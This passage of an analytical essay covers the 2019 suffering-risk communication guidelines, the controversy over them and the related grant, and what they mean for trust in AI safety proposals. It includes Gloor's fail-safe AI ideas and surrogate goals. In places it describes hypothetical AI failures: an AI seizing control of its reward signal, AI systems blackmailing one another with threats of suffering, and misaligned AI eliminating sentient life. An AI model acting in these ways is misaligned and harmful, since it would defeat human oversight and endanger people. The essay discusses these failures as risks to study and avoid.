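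He asks them to acknowledge that the future might contain great suffering even if humanity survives, for example because of conflict between AI systems. They should avoid giving the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. They should also state any assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that the existence of many happy generations would be very valuable. Where an audience seems receptive, they might discuss ways to limit astronomical harms. Beckstead put this request in bold because it mattered especially to the Foundation. He also suggests that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism ask someone like Vollmer or Gloor for comments.

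Five organisations endorsed his guidelines: Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom, MacAskill, Carl Shulman and Toby Ord also endorsed them. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, two Oxford research institutes that the Foundation had hoped to reach, are not listed as endorsers, although Bostrom directed the former.

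| | The Foundation's guidelines | Beckstead's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intended readers | Anyone working to reduce suffering in the long-term future | Mainly organisations writing about longtermism and existential risk |
| Main concession | Say less about how the future could be bad overall | Admit that the future could go badly even if humanity survives |
| Treatment of the other side's values | Include the best arguments for them | State the assumptions that the other side might reject |
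| Advice on withholding work | Reconsider publishing the riskiest texts | Discuss limiting harms only with receptive audiences |
| If cooperation conflicts with honesty | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |
| Violence | Unacceptable | Unacceptable, in nearly identical words |

### From private circulation to a public dispute

On 18 July 2019 Stefan Torges, one of the Foundation's two executive directors, sent both documents to Simon Knutsson. Knutsson was then a doctoral student at Stockholm University, had worked for the Foundational Research Institute, and still appeared on its website. Torges called the guidelines a "coordinated effort". He accepted that the Foundation would do less to promote pessimism and concern about suffering risks, but expected more widely read texts to take its perspective into account. Its staff had already commented on material by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming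 book about existential risk.

Knutsson objected to the whole arrangement. On 26 July Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world-destruction argument, which a journal had just accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges didn't pursue it. The same day Torges asked if he could tell Beckstead that Knutsson was uncomfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic, and mentioned that the Global Priorities Institute had similar reservations. Three days later Knutsson proposed that the Institute remove him from its website, which it did.

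Knutsson (2019) went public on 16 October with *Problems in effective altruism and existential risk and what to do about them*, which he later expanded. It quotes long passages from the guidelines and says the people who wrote them could publish the rest. In December the Effective Altruism Foundation released both documents with its annual review, saying it agreed with community members who had asked for openness.

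Knutsson says that the Foundation would not let him see the July version of its guidelines again, and he suspects that it softened them in September after he complained. He recalls that the Foundation perhaps told writers in July to "strongly consider" certain references, where the September text has only "consider". The version in circulation when the Foundation received its grant may therefore have been stronger than the public one.

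### How the grant and the guidelines were connected

Good Ventures, which funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, dates the $1 million award to July 2019. The grant was for two years and, if spent evenly, would have covered about half of the Foundation's planned 2020 budget of $994,000. The Foundation also had 15 months of reserves, so it could have operated without the grant for a while.

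Open Philanthropy names Beckstead and Claire Zabel as the grant's investigators. It writes on the grant page that it shares the aim of preventing suffering but thinks speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive without careful communication. It had therefore felt "ambivalent" about the Foundation's work. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage the Foundation and similar grantees to put more emphasis on objectives that different value systems share. Foundation staff reviewed the page before publication. It doesn't mention the guidelines.

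In its review that December, the Foundation wrote that it expected the guidelines to make major funders more interested in suffering risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. It did not call the guidelines a condition of the grant.

Knutsson gathered from a conversation with a Foundation manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He also says someone told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding in future if he followed them.

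According to *E-mail exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project* (Knutsson, 2019), he then asked whether the grant had been explicitly or implicitly conditional on the guidelines, and whether Beckstead had influenced the Foundation's text as part of his job. By his summary, a communications officer replied twice that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the grant page. According to *Message exchange with EAF* (Knutsson, 2019), he asked Torges similar questions, including whether anyone outside the Foundation had helped choose the suggested reading. Torges first answered that he couldn't share more information, and then that the Foundation wasn't interested in discussing the matter with Knutsson. By late January 2020, Knutsson had seen no reply from Beckstead.

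The guidelines and the grant were connected, as the Foundation said, but it is unknown whether anyone made one a condition of the other. A formal condition may not have been necessary, because an organisation that knows what worries a funder can address the worry without being told to. A funder can reasonably decline to support work that it thinks might get people hurt. But Beckstead had several roles at once: he investigated the grant, wrote one half of the guidelines, and had defended a view about the value of the future that the other half advised people to cite. Even if he behaved impeccably, outsiders had no way to tell, and the refusals to answer made that worse.

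### Whether the exchange was lopsided

In the comments on the Foundation's review, one reader complained that the trade looked asymmetric. Classical utilitarians gave up little by mentioning astronomical suffering, since they already think it would be terrible. Suffering-focused writers had to cite arguments against their own values and tone down arguments against the classical view in return for grant money. The reader thought this might still be a good deal for anyone who mainly wanted practical work on suffering risks, but a loss for anyone who wanted to spread suffering-focused ethics.

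The Foundation replied that the two documents made fairly similar requests, and that balanced arguments would persuade more people in effective altruism anyway. It said most of the people it had consulted were in favour, and it promised to review the guidelines after a year and drop them if they worked badly. The reader partly accepted this, writing that the two sides still dealt differently with each other's concerns, but that this was perhaps fair.

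Beckstead's text supports the Foundation on one point. He asks longtermists to reveal their assumptions about value, including the assumption that future lives will be good on average, which goes beyond admitting that suffering is bad. But he doesn't ask them to present the best arguments for negative utilitarianism, or even to mention it. Presenting the best case against one's own view can take up much of an essay, far more than the sentence needed to state an assumption.

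Knutsson's complaints about reading lists make the difference look larger. He describes a Centre for Effective Altruism syllabus whose section on the far future lists seven texts, three of them by the Centre's trustees and none by pessimists such as David Benatar. If that syllabus was typical, the larger group was recommending its own work to students while the smaller group was advising its members to also recommend the larger group's work. A defender could reply that the larger group's views were much closer to what most people believe, so it had less reason to explain the alternatives.

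The guidelines also restricted suffering-focused writers more than their critics. Beckstead's guidelines don't ask critics of negative utilitarianism to stop using the world-destruction argument, although it draws attention to the option of killing everyone whichever side uses it. Ord's essay, with its remark about violent means, stayed online. A suffering-focused writer who wanted to reply that classical utilitarianism has the same problem would have to discuss killing everyone, which the Foundation's guidelines discouraged. If writers had followed those guidelines strictly, the accusation would have stayed public while one of the best replies moved to private documents.

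### Pressure on philosophical argument

Knutsson's paper makes exactly that reply, and the Foundation's guidelines seem to treat it as an example of risky content. They don't name the paper, but the passage about risky content apparently links to it, as well as to an essay by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger on "benevolent artificial anti-natalism" and a paper by Bostrom on information hazards. The links come in the same order as the three kinds of risky content, which suggests that Knutsson's paper illustrates the second kind, texts that draw attention to the option of destroying the world. A link doesn't always mark a text as risky, since Bostrom's paper is about how knowledge can be dangerous, but it is hard to see another reason for linking to Knutsson's paper.

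Knutsson describes two other occasions when he thought Foundation staff might be steering debate. In September 2019 someone quoted his paper in an Effective Altruism Forum post asking how utilitarians felt about thought experiments in which someone replaces humanity. According to Knutsson, Vollmer told him he had spoken to the poster beforehand and might have discouraged the post if it had used a "world destruction" framing. On the other occasion, Torges contacted a philosophy professor who was due to argue in a seminar that it is not unreasonable to think extinction would be good overall. Knutsson doesn't know what Torges said, and grants that a warning about how extremists might read such things would have been fine.

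The Forum post went up anyway, and the paper appeared under its original title. Knutsson says he hadn't minded when somebody else suggested a late change to the paper. He minded when Torges asked because Torges's organisation had just received the grant. That distinction seems reasonable. Knutsson also understood the guidelines to be binding on people the Foundation employed or funded, and in a field with few funders, people can feel pressure to follow advice from a funder's grantee.

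Knutsson is less convincing about motives. He doubts that fear of violence was the whole explanation, because Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom had all promoted ideas close to classical utilitarianism, which could also justify killing everyone if happier beings took our place. He suspects they were mainly worried about killing that would prevent a vast and happy future, and that Beckstead saw a chance to suppress a rival view, but he offers no direct evidence for this. In the guidelines, Beckstead also warns his own side that naive consequentialism can lead people to do real harm, and he recommends reading about the unilateralist's curse and moral trade, which is some evidence that he worried about fanatics in general.

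Knutsson also recalls that, some years earlier, Gloor and MacAskill discussed a compromise under which effective altruists would treat suffering as perhaps two or three times as important as happiness. He doesn't know whether they agreed on anything. Brian Tomasik's bargains divide resources between people who continue to disagree. A bargain about how much suffering matters is odder, because an agreement between two people is no evidence about which of them is right. The 2019 guidelines fall somewhere between the two, since they ask people to change what they write about but not what they believe.

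Many commenters on the Forum were unimpressed with Knutsson's essay. In the thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Peter Hurford called it a "petty drama piece" and found it very reasonable to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world. He objected that Knutsson had barely tried to verify his claims and had given the people he accused no chance to reply. Another commenter criticised the publication of confidential correspondence, and someone else thought a better-researched essay a third as long could have been valuable. An anonymous academic defended Knutsson's complaint that Ord had left out the replacement argument, and someone replied that Ord's essay wasn't an academic paper. Knutsson had to correct one claim, about who had written part of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. That is a reason to be cautious about his reports of conversations,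 but the documents and the grant page don't depend on his word.

He said he hadn't contacted people first because he feared for his safety. He was worried about a stranger who cared enormously about a vast, happy future and thought he stood in its way, rather than about anyone he named. Each side was afraid of what an unknown follower of the other side's ethics might do.

### Honesty, safety and secrecy

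The Foundation's best defence against the charge of manipulation is that its guidelines put honesty first. They allow writers to mention opposing views without endorsing them, and tell writers to choose honesty if it conflicts with cooperation. Beckstead says much the same, and adds that nobody should cite work they think doesn't deserve it or make an idea sound more plausible than they find it. Someone who followed these rules would not have to say anything false.

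Knutsson's main complaint is about silence, and a writer can stay silent without being dishonest. If every suffering-focused researcher independently decided that practical topics were more useful, readers would see many essays about AI safety and few about whether the future will be worth having. They might conclude that hardly anyone doubts it will be, even though no single author had misled them. Readers could have better allowed for what was missing if they had known about the guidelines, but these were kept private.

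The safety argument is that careful wording usually has few drawbacks and might prevent harm to people who never agreed to bear the risk. This is a good reason to leave out methods and not to praise attempts to cause extinction, but a weaker reason to avoid discussing a philosophical objection that had been in print since 1958 and that opponents of negative utilitarianism kept repeating. Nobody has measured whether the guidelines made anyone less likely to be violent, and there is no obvious way to do so.

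The Effective Altruism Foundation also wanted trust, which the secrecy probably damaged to some extent. A reader who discovers that an author followed unpublished advice about which beliefs to play down may wonder what the author really thinks. David Pearce's suggestion that negative utilitarians drop the label creates the same difficulty. In its 2019 review, under mistakes and lessons learned, the Foundation admitted that it had not sought feedback systematically enough, that some people in its network were unhappy with the result, and that it should have published the full guidelines sooner.

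After the guidelines were published, the reader who had raised the charge of asymmetry asked whether people could still argue against working on extinction risk, or in favour of voluntary extinction, if they did so honestly and civilly. Vollmer's short answer to the first question was "sure, that seems fine". His short answer to the second was that such arguments might inspire riskier content and that a lot depended on framing and context. He offered to say more in private. From this answer, someone who wanted to defend a peaceful end to humanity, as Benatar does, could not have known in advance whether the Foundation would object.

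The same reader had suggested that it might be best to have two organisations, one working on suffering risks and stressing moral uncertainty, and the other arguing for suffering-focused ethics. A similar division now exists, since the Center for Reducing Suffering argues openly for suffering-focused views.

### Whether the guidelines are still in use

The Foundation had promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020. By then Vollmer had left, and the Foundation's work on suffering risks had moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* postponed the reassessment by a few months. A year later, *CLR's Annual Report 2021* announced that, after talking to staff at Open Philanthropy, CLR had extended its commitment to the guidelines until at least the end of 2022. CLR had spent less time on the review than it wanted and planned a more thorough one.

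The result of that review, if it took place, is not publicly known. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, staff said they were careful in how they communicated about suffering risks and that this limited their outreach. That is consistent with the guidelines but doesn't show that they were still in force. The centre had also given a separate reason for caution in its 2021 report, where it said that drawing attention to suffering risks could itself be harmful and that much of its research therefore stayed unpublished.

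The Effective Altruism Foundation is no longer active as of 2025 and directs supporters to the centre. The last known commitment to the guidelines has expired, and it is unclear whether anyone renewed it or whether people kept following the guidelines without a formal commitment.

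## How suspicion bears on AI safety proposals

A researcher might propose a way to make a failed AI system do less harm. If colleagues know that this researcher would not much mind humanity dying out, they may wonder whether "less harm" includes keeping people alive. This matters even if the researcher is neither violent nor dishonest, because safety measures can have side effects, and people look hardest for the ones they care about.

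This doubt is about ordinary technical work by people who reject violence, so it could affect far more of them than the fear of a lone attacker does. In an AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks directs much the same suspicion at classical utilitarians in AI companies, who don't put suffering first.

### Gloor's case for fail-safe measures

Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, begins by listing what has to go right for AI to bring about a utopia. The right people have to build the most powerful system, know which values to give it, work out how to build those values in, and protect it from failures that are hard to foresee. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes only has to steer away from certain futures, which should be easier than reaching a particular one.

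AI failures can differ enormously in how much suffering they cause. People might keep control of a superintelligent AI but give it cruel or careless aims. In one of Gloor's examples, everyone alive receives a planet or a galaxy to rule without restrictions, and some of the new rulers are psychopaths. Careful designers might also produce what Gloor calls a near miss, in which they try to define happy beings but make a mistake, and the AI fills the universe with miserable ones. If nobody controls the AI, it might create suffering minds because they are useful, as workers or in simulations of evolution.

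Even uncontrolled AIs could differ in how much suffering they cause. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to use nearly all its resources on paperclips, while one whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip would have vast resources left over for defence, research and simulations, any of which might involve suffering. Gloor therefore wants to steer away from AIs whose goals are easy to satisfy. He worries especially about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by pursuing a reward signal, because a clever enough system might take control of the signal and then use its resources to guard it.

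Gloor's other proposals include backup goals and dummy goals. A backup goal would take over if an AI's main goal failed certain safety tests, and would be simpler, less ambitious and less likely to end in disaster. Dummy goals are for early experiments. They would be easy to program and interesting enough for researchers to measure progress, and they would do little damage if an experimental system unexpectedly became superintelligent. Gloor also suggests first solving the problems that could lead to the worst near misses. He warns that none of this work should speed up AI development.

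Gloor calls such measures positive, or "at worst 'unobjectionable'", from the perspective of virtually all other value systems. That seems right for measures that steer away from paperclip protectors. Both kinds of paperclip AI would probably kill us, so someone who cares only about human survival loses nothing if the less cruel kind becomes more likely.

It is less clearly right about backup goals. Strict safety tests would often trigger the backup, sometimes when the main goal would have led to a wonderful future, while lenient tests would let more near misses through. A person who mostly fears suffering will want stricter tests than a person who mostly hopes for a utopia. Gloor admits that it would be hard to find tests that people with different values could all accept, which makes the proposal more contentious than "unobjectionable" suggests.

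His tone could also worry a suspicious reader. He writes that, from a suffering-focused perspective, human extinction is not the main reason to worry about AI. He sums up the idea of failing gracefully by imagining an end of the world that "could have been (much) worse". The idea is sensible, because if AI kills everyone, it is better that it does not torture anyone as well. But the reader may notice that he does not measure success by whether people survive.

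### His conclusions about extinction and alignment

Gloor dealt with extinction more directly in 2018, concluding that "downside-focused" views, which in practice mainly recommend making bad things less likely, give people little reason to prioritise preventing it. He guessed that a catastrophe such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic had roughly an 80 to 90 per cent chance of merely delaying space colonisation. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make colonisation, and the suffering it might cause, 10 to 20 per cent more likely. It would also avoid a recovery in which worse values might take hold. Gloor thought the harm was greater than this benefit, but was not confident.

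Gloor reached a different conclusion about AI, because a misaligned superintelligence would itself probably colonise space. An AI that cared about suffering would accept some inefficiency to avoid causing it, for example by running fewer or less detailed simulations. He thought the main danger was that alignment research might turn complete failures into near misses. He expected alignment work to be about neutral or slightly good for reducing suffering if researchers ignored this danger, and very good if they took care to avoid it.

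Gloor favoured AI that people could correct after a mistake, and thought developers should not try to build human values in full into early systems. He noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, had recently made the same recommendation. That should reassure a suspicious colleague more than any statement of good intentions from Gloor, because Yudkowsky wants humanity to survive.

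Gloor also considered a future that is wonderful except that a particular problem makes some people suffer terribly. Someone could either solve the problem and leave the rest of that future intact, or prevent the entire future, including its happiness. Almost everybody would welcome the first approach, but only people who care about little except suffering would welcome the second. Gloor recommended the first, citing cooperation and moral uncertainty, and wrote that people with downside-focused views should not increase the risk of extinction. Vollmer and colleagues, who include Gloor, later cited his discussion of cooperation as an example of balanced writing. But an outsider may still worry about someone who needs arguments from cooperation and moral uncertainty to prefer the first approach.

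One reader complained that "downside-focused" covers people who want very different things, since an absolute negative utilitarian might welcome the end of the world while someone who gave suffering a little extra weight would not. Gloor replied that, as a rough estimate, a person would have to count extreme suffering perhaps 100 times as heavily as extreme happiness before their practical priorities changed. If that is approximately right, many people who say suffering matters more than happiness would still want to prevent extinction, and colleagues who distrust all of them are mistaken.

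### An example with invented numbers

A measure might halve the chance of a future full of suffering, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but raise the chance of extinction from 10 per cent to 13 per cent. Two people might agree on these probabilities, and score the future full of suffering at −200 and every other future with people in it at 0, but disagree about how bad extinction is.

| | No measure | Measure raises extinction risk | Measure leaves extinction risk alone |
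|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a future full of suffering | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of extinction | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| Expected value if extinction scores −100 | −14 | −15 | −12 |
| Expected value if extinction scores 0 | −4 | −2 | −2 |

The measure lowers the expected value from −14 to −15 for the person who scores extinction at −100, but raises it from −4 to −2 for the person who scores extinction at 0. If the measure leaves the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, both gain 2 points and have no reason to disagree about it.

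Everyone values the future with less suffering at 2 points. If extinction scores −E, three extra percentage points of extinction risk lower the expected score by 0.03E, so the measure is worthwhile whenever E is less than about 67. A person could think extinction is a serious disaster, a quarter as bad as the future full of suffering (E = 50), and still sincerely recommend the measure.

The person who scores extinction at 0 is not trying to cause it, but they gain exactly 2 points whether or not the measure raises the risk of extinction, so their own values give them no reason to find out whether it does. A strict negative utilitarian would count the added risk as a benefit. If they score ordinary futures at −1 because those futures contain some suffering, three extra percentage points of extinction risk are worth 0.03 to them. That is tiny next to the main effect, but everyone else would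 count the added risk as a harm.

### What an outsider has to check

Suppose the proposer assures an outsider, who scores extinction at −100, that the measure does not change the risk of extinction. The outsider gains 2 points if this is true and loses 1 if the risk rises to 13 per cent, so accepting the measure is worthwhile if the assurance has more than a one in three chance of being true. If the hidden side effect could instead raise the risk to 20 per cent, the outsider could lose 8 points and should accept only if the assurance has more than an 80 per cent chance of being true.

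Who proposes an AI safety measure matters because nobody can estimate the chance that AI will cause extinction to within a few percentage points. An outsider therefore has to rely partly on the proposer's judgement, and the proposer's values affect how carefully they are likely to have examined the risks.

Suppose ten possible measures would each halve the chance of a future full of suffering, but three would also raise the risk of extinction to 20 per cent, and it takes hard work to discover which. A proposer who doesn't care about extinction skips this work and picks a measure at random, which has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, below the 80 per cent the outsider needs. A proposer who does care finds and discards two of the three bad measures before choosing. Seven of the remaining eight are safe, so the chance rises to 87.5 per cent. The outsider should accept only the second proposer's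 recommendation, even though both proposers are honest and may recommend the same measure.

The obvious remedy is to have someone who fears extinction do the checking. They would need to ask whether the measure makes the AI more likely to fail, what would happen to people if it failed, and whether the work would take researchers or money away from preventing failure. For Gloor's backup goal, they would want to know who sets the safety tests and whether anyone could reverse the switch to the backup. These questions are about how the measure works, so people can make progress on them without agreeing on a probability.

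Suffering-focused researchers have the same reason to check other people's proposals. Suppose an alignment method lowers the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 8 per cent but makes near misses more common, so that the chance of a future full of suffering rises from 2 per cent to 4 per cent. The expected value would fall from −14 to −16 for the outsider in the example, who cares about both outcomes, although someone who counted only extinction would see an improvement.

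### Evidence that mistrust did damage

In their 2019 guidelines, Vollmer and colleagues warned that their community would probably be shut out of the best networks and out of work on AI alignment if it promoted the three beliefs they considered dangerous in combination. They attributed this to "mistrust people have formed about our community", or about what people took to be that community. They also warned that any further work would be impossible if the community came to be despised. They hoped that careful communication would instead bring regular research retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people, and better access to donors and talent.

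This was a prediction, and they didn't describe anyone turning them away. The closest thing to a report of past exclusion is the Effective Altruism Foundation's statement that the two groups had hardly worked together before 2018, despite similar philosophical views and a shared interest in AI.

Relations then seem to have improved. In May 2019, between the first draft of the guidelines in March and the Open Philanthropy grant in July, the Foundation held a two-and-a-half-day workshop near San Francisco called "Preventing disvalue from AI". It drew 21 AI safety and strategy researchers from organisations including DeepMind, OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute. They rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and estimated that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would have done otherwise.

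All of this evidence comes from the Foundation, which had reason to tell donors that a divide existed and that its work was closing the divide. The Foundation also collected the ratings itself, from people who had accepted its invitation. The workshop is evidence that researchers at leading organisations were willing to spend time with the Foundation's staff, but not that the guidelines made them willing, because nobody knows how many would have come a year earlier.

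The lack of collaboration also has more ordinary explanations. The Foundation had put more effort into public moral advocacy in earlier years. In the same review, it admitted that it had produced less written research than planned and that its research team had no leader with academic experience. An alignment researcher could easily have overlooked such a group without distrusting it. People on the other side had also given some help much earlier. In his 2016 paper, Gloor credits Carl Shulman, who later endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, with the idea behind the paperclip protector, and thanks the AI researcher Jan Leike for comments.

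Few accounts come from people who hold this suspicion. The closest is an admission by Open Philanthropy, a funder, that it had felt ambivalent about the Foundation's work. No AI company or alignment group appears to have publicly described refusing to work with someone because of their views on suffering. This is weak evidence that it never happened, because people who avoid a colleague rarely announce it.

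Outside researchers who commented publicly mostly discussed whether the work was useful. When the Foundation released a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, one alignment researcher thought it made sense for people who considered suffering risks far worse than extinction. For people who did not, the researcher expected other safety work to do more good, because an AI that doesn't care about people seemed a more likely danger than one that makes them suffer. Another researcher was unsure what counted as a suffering risk, and asked whether a future with many planets like today's Earth would qualify. They also wondered whether an explicit ethical agenda might drive away potential partners, such as an AI developer who wanted factory farming to continue.

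The Foundation changed its definition of a suffering risk partly because of how others might react. Gloor later explained that he and his colleagues had adopted the stricter definition while coordinating with people who didn't put suffering first. Under the original definition, a galaxy-wide utopia could count as a suffering risk if its inhabitants had occasional headaches. Gloor and his colleagues feared that this made suffering risks look unimportant, and that calling such a utopia a risk might suggest that somebody ought to prevent it.

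If mistrust did keep the groups apart, it probably hurt the smaller one more. Gloor came to think that alignment researchers were best placed to reduce the suffering risks that come directly from AI, because the work requires understanding how people design and train these systems. Most specialists in suffering risks lacked those skills. He urged alignment researchers not to assume that someone else was handling the problem.

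### Research on conflict between AI systems

The Foundation's agenda on conflict was intended to identify work that both groups would value. Its main author said in discussion that its topics were meant to matter to people who weren't especially worried about suffering risks. The premise is that threats may be among the largest sources of future suffering. For example, a ruthless AI might threaten to create suffering minds unless a compassionate AI gives up its resources, and the compassionate AI would be vulnerable to this threat because it cares about suffering.

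One idea for dealing with such blackmail is a surrogate goal. The compassionate AI commits itself to treating some harmless event, such as the destruction of a worthless token, as if it were as bad as the harm a blackmailer would otherwise threaten. The blackmailer can then do just as well by threatening the token, and if negotiations fail and the threat is carried out, nobody suffers. The agenda also covers how AIs could make credible commitments, how they might bargain without destructive fights, and how the people overseeing them would behave.

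Outsiders can trust this kind of work comparatively easily. Almost nobody wants powerful AIs to fight, and it isn't obvious how a better bargaining method would make extinction more likely. DiGiovanni prefers targeted research of this kind to broad attempts to change society, because broad attempts affect many things at once and could backfire. He also recommends better coordination between AI companies and better security within them, which people worried about extinction want too.

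Even the research on bargaining could have side effects. An AI that can prove it will keep its promises can also prove it will carry out its threats. When a reader asked the Foundation about its approach, the answer included "making the future less multipolar", meaning fewer rival powers. A single dominant AI or government would have nobody to fight, but many people fear that outcome at least as much as conflict. So an outsider could welcome the research on bargaining and still oppose this part of the strategy.

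### Common ground and shared risk factors

The Center for Reducing Suffering has looked for agreement more broadly. Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, lists aims that nearly everyone concerned with the long-term future can share. They should want more people to care about all sentient beings, humanity to avoid large wars and think carefully before it deploys powerful technologies, and political systems to keep malevolent people from gaining permanent control. He worries that a movement whose members discuss only their disagreements will descend into infighting.

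Baumann defines the shared goal as improving the long-term future "assuming civilisation does not go extinct". He adds in a note that many value systems also favour preventing extinction, but that not all suffering-focused views do. The note is honest, but his definition sets aside the question that makes people suspicious, which is whether those who prioritise suffering would want to prevent extinction.

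In the earlier example, the measure reduces the share of futures in which civilisation survives from 90 to 87 per cent. It also reduces the share of all futures that are full of suffering from 2 to 1 per cent, or from about 2.2 to about 1.1 per cent of those in which civilisation survives. Anyone who looks only at the futures in which civilisation survives will see a clear improvement and miss the three-point rise in extinction risk. For the person who scores extinction at −100, that rise is why the measure does more harm than good.

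Baumann's own suggestions probably don't have this problem, because a great-power war would raise both risks. But his definition would allow a proposal that did, so it also needs to require that the work not make extinction more likely. Later work associated with the Center comes close to adding this requirement by describing the common ground as targeted, "non-extinctionist" efforts against suffering risks.

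That later work borrows the idea of a risk factor from medicine. Smoking makes several diseases more likely, so a doctor can advise a patient to quit without knowing which of them the patient would have developed. Similarly, sadism among the powerful or escalating conflict could contribute to many different disasters. Such factors may also make each other worse, so it could be better to keep all of them fairly low than to eliminate one and neglect the rest. The work also compares the future to a lottery in which some of the prizes are terrible. Preventing extinction alone is like buying more tickets, while reducing suffering risks improves the tickets we already have. People who disagree about how much to do to prevent extinction can therefore still agree to reduce suffering risks.

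A critic could object that talk of common ground hides real disagreement. Two people may both support "a better long-term future" when one means a future with billions of happy people and the other means a future with as little torture as possible. They can work together for years on preventing war without noticing the difference. They will discover it when they have to choose between two safety measures, which is a bad time to find out. A colleague who learns only then that the other person isn't troubled by extinction may also feel deceived, even if nobody lied. Baumann advises spending less time on the remaining differences, though he doesn't want to discourage discussion of them.

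Focusing on shared aims may not be the best way to cooperate. A commenter on Baumann's essay pointed out that people could specialise instead, some working on extinction and others on fail-safe AI. Suppose, as the commenter did purely for illustration, that this halved both risks in the example, to 5 per cent for extinction and 1 per cent for the future full of suffering. The expected value would rise from −14 to −7 for the person who scores extinction at −100, and from −4 to −2 for the person who scores it at 0. Both might do worse if everybody worked on a third problem that they all considered fairly important. Specialising also brings the disagreement into the open, since each side knows what the other is working on and why. However, the arrangement depends on each group being able to trust the other's work.

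### Suffering in AI governance

People now also look for agreement on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that influence how people develop and use AI. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* recommends taking AI seriously without focusing on it exclusively. It describes even progress on alignment as risky, because people could misuse an AI that reliably follows instructions, and because an AI could fulfil its instructions in a perverse way. It recommends building a field of people who work on suffering and AI governance, and researching neglected subjects such as suffering in artificial minds.

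The essay doesn't discuss extinction. That is natural in advice for people who already want to reduce suffering, but the omission may worry an outsider who sees alignment mainly as a way to stop AI from killing everyone. The same outsider would have questions about the Center's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*. It proposes examining existing policies, many of which aim to prevent cyberattacks, bioweapons or extinction, and modifying them where that would reduce suffering. This is common ground only if the modified policies would serve their original purposes as well as before.

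Some of the work is easy to check. In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart reports an analysis with Ronen Bar of international frameworks for governing AI. They found that the frameworks systematically leave out animals' interests, and that the few that mention animals usually treat them as a resource for people or as part of an ecosystem. Anyone can compare these findings with the frameworks, whatever Stewart and Bar think about extinction. A proposal to give animals more protection also wouldn't obviously put humanity at risk.

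In July 2026, Leighton and Veldran argued in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* that policymakers have largely overlooked the suffering AI could cause. They discuss people misusing AI and AI escaping control with the wrong goals, but they especially emphasise uncontrolled AI that has faithfully learned our present values. Such an AI might expand factory farming, or make current attitudes permanent before people can improve them. They call for governments and developers to prioritise preventing suffering, assess how AI systems affect it, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally.

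Leighton and Veldran's list of dangers from misaligned AI includes AI killing humans because they are in the way and the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life. R. N. Smart used the same adjective for his world-exploder. By listing this elimination as a danger, Leighton and Veldran openly reject what critics fear suffering-focused people secretly want. Their demand for human control also suggests that they reject it. These statements are better evidence of their views than silence would be, but they treat the elimination of life as a result of misalignment and don't address the case of a person who builds an AI to do it on purpose.

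Mistrust may not be the main obstacle to such proposals in government. In *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, Leighton, who heads the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering, asks how anyone can talk about compassion in a security briefing "without getting laughed out of the building". An official who has never heard of negative utilitarianism may still find the subject embarrassing, or less urgent than national security.

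*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* recommends a more dramatic approach, arguing that leaders have become used to warnings of extinction but would recoil from the thought of their own children living in endless pain under an AI. It also suggests that a rule against building AI that could cause lasting suffering might unite AI safety researchers with animal welfare and human rights groups. One commenter doubted that the reason leaders ignore the warnings is that death doesn't sound bad enough, and pointed out that suffering risks are even more speculative than extinction. The essay concedes that they are less likely.

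This approach could also revive the suspicion it might seem to avoid. The Foundation's guidelines discouraged graphic descriptions of suffering because they could lead people to misjudge how likely that suffering is and to make rash decisions. The essay also claims that aligning only one AI might do more harm than good, because rival AIs could torture people to blackmail it. Someone who believed this might oppose an alignment project that others saw as humanity's best hope.

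People can support the same list of dangers and still choose differently between them. Two people could both endorse Leighton and Veldran's list while one scores extinction at −100 and the other at −1. They would agree about factory farming, AI weapons and human control, but disagree about the measure that raises the risk of extinction to 13 per cent. Colleagues would learn more about someone's views by asking about that measure than by asking whether they support the list.
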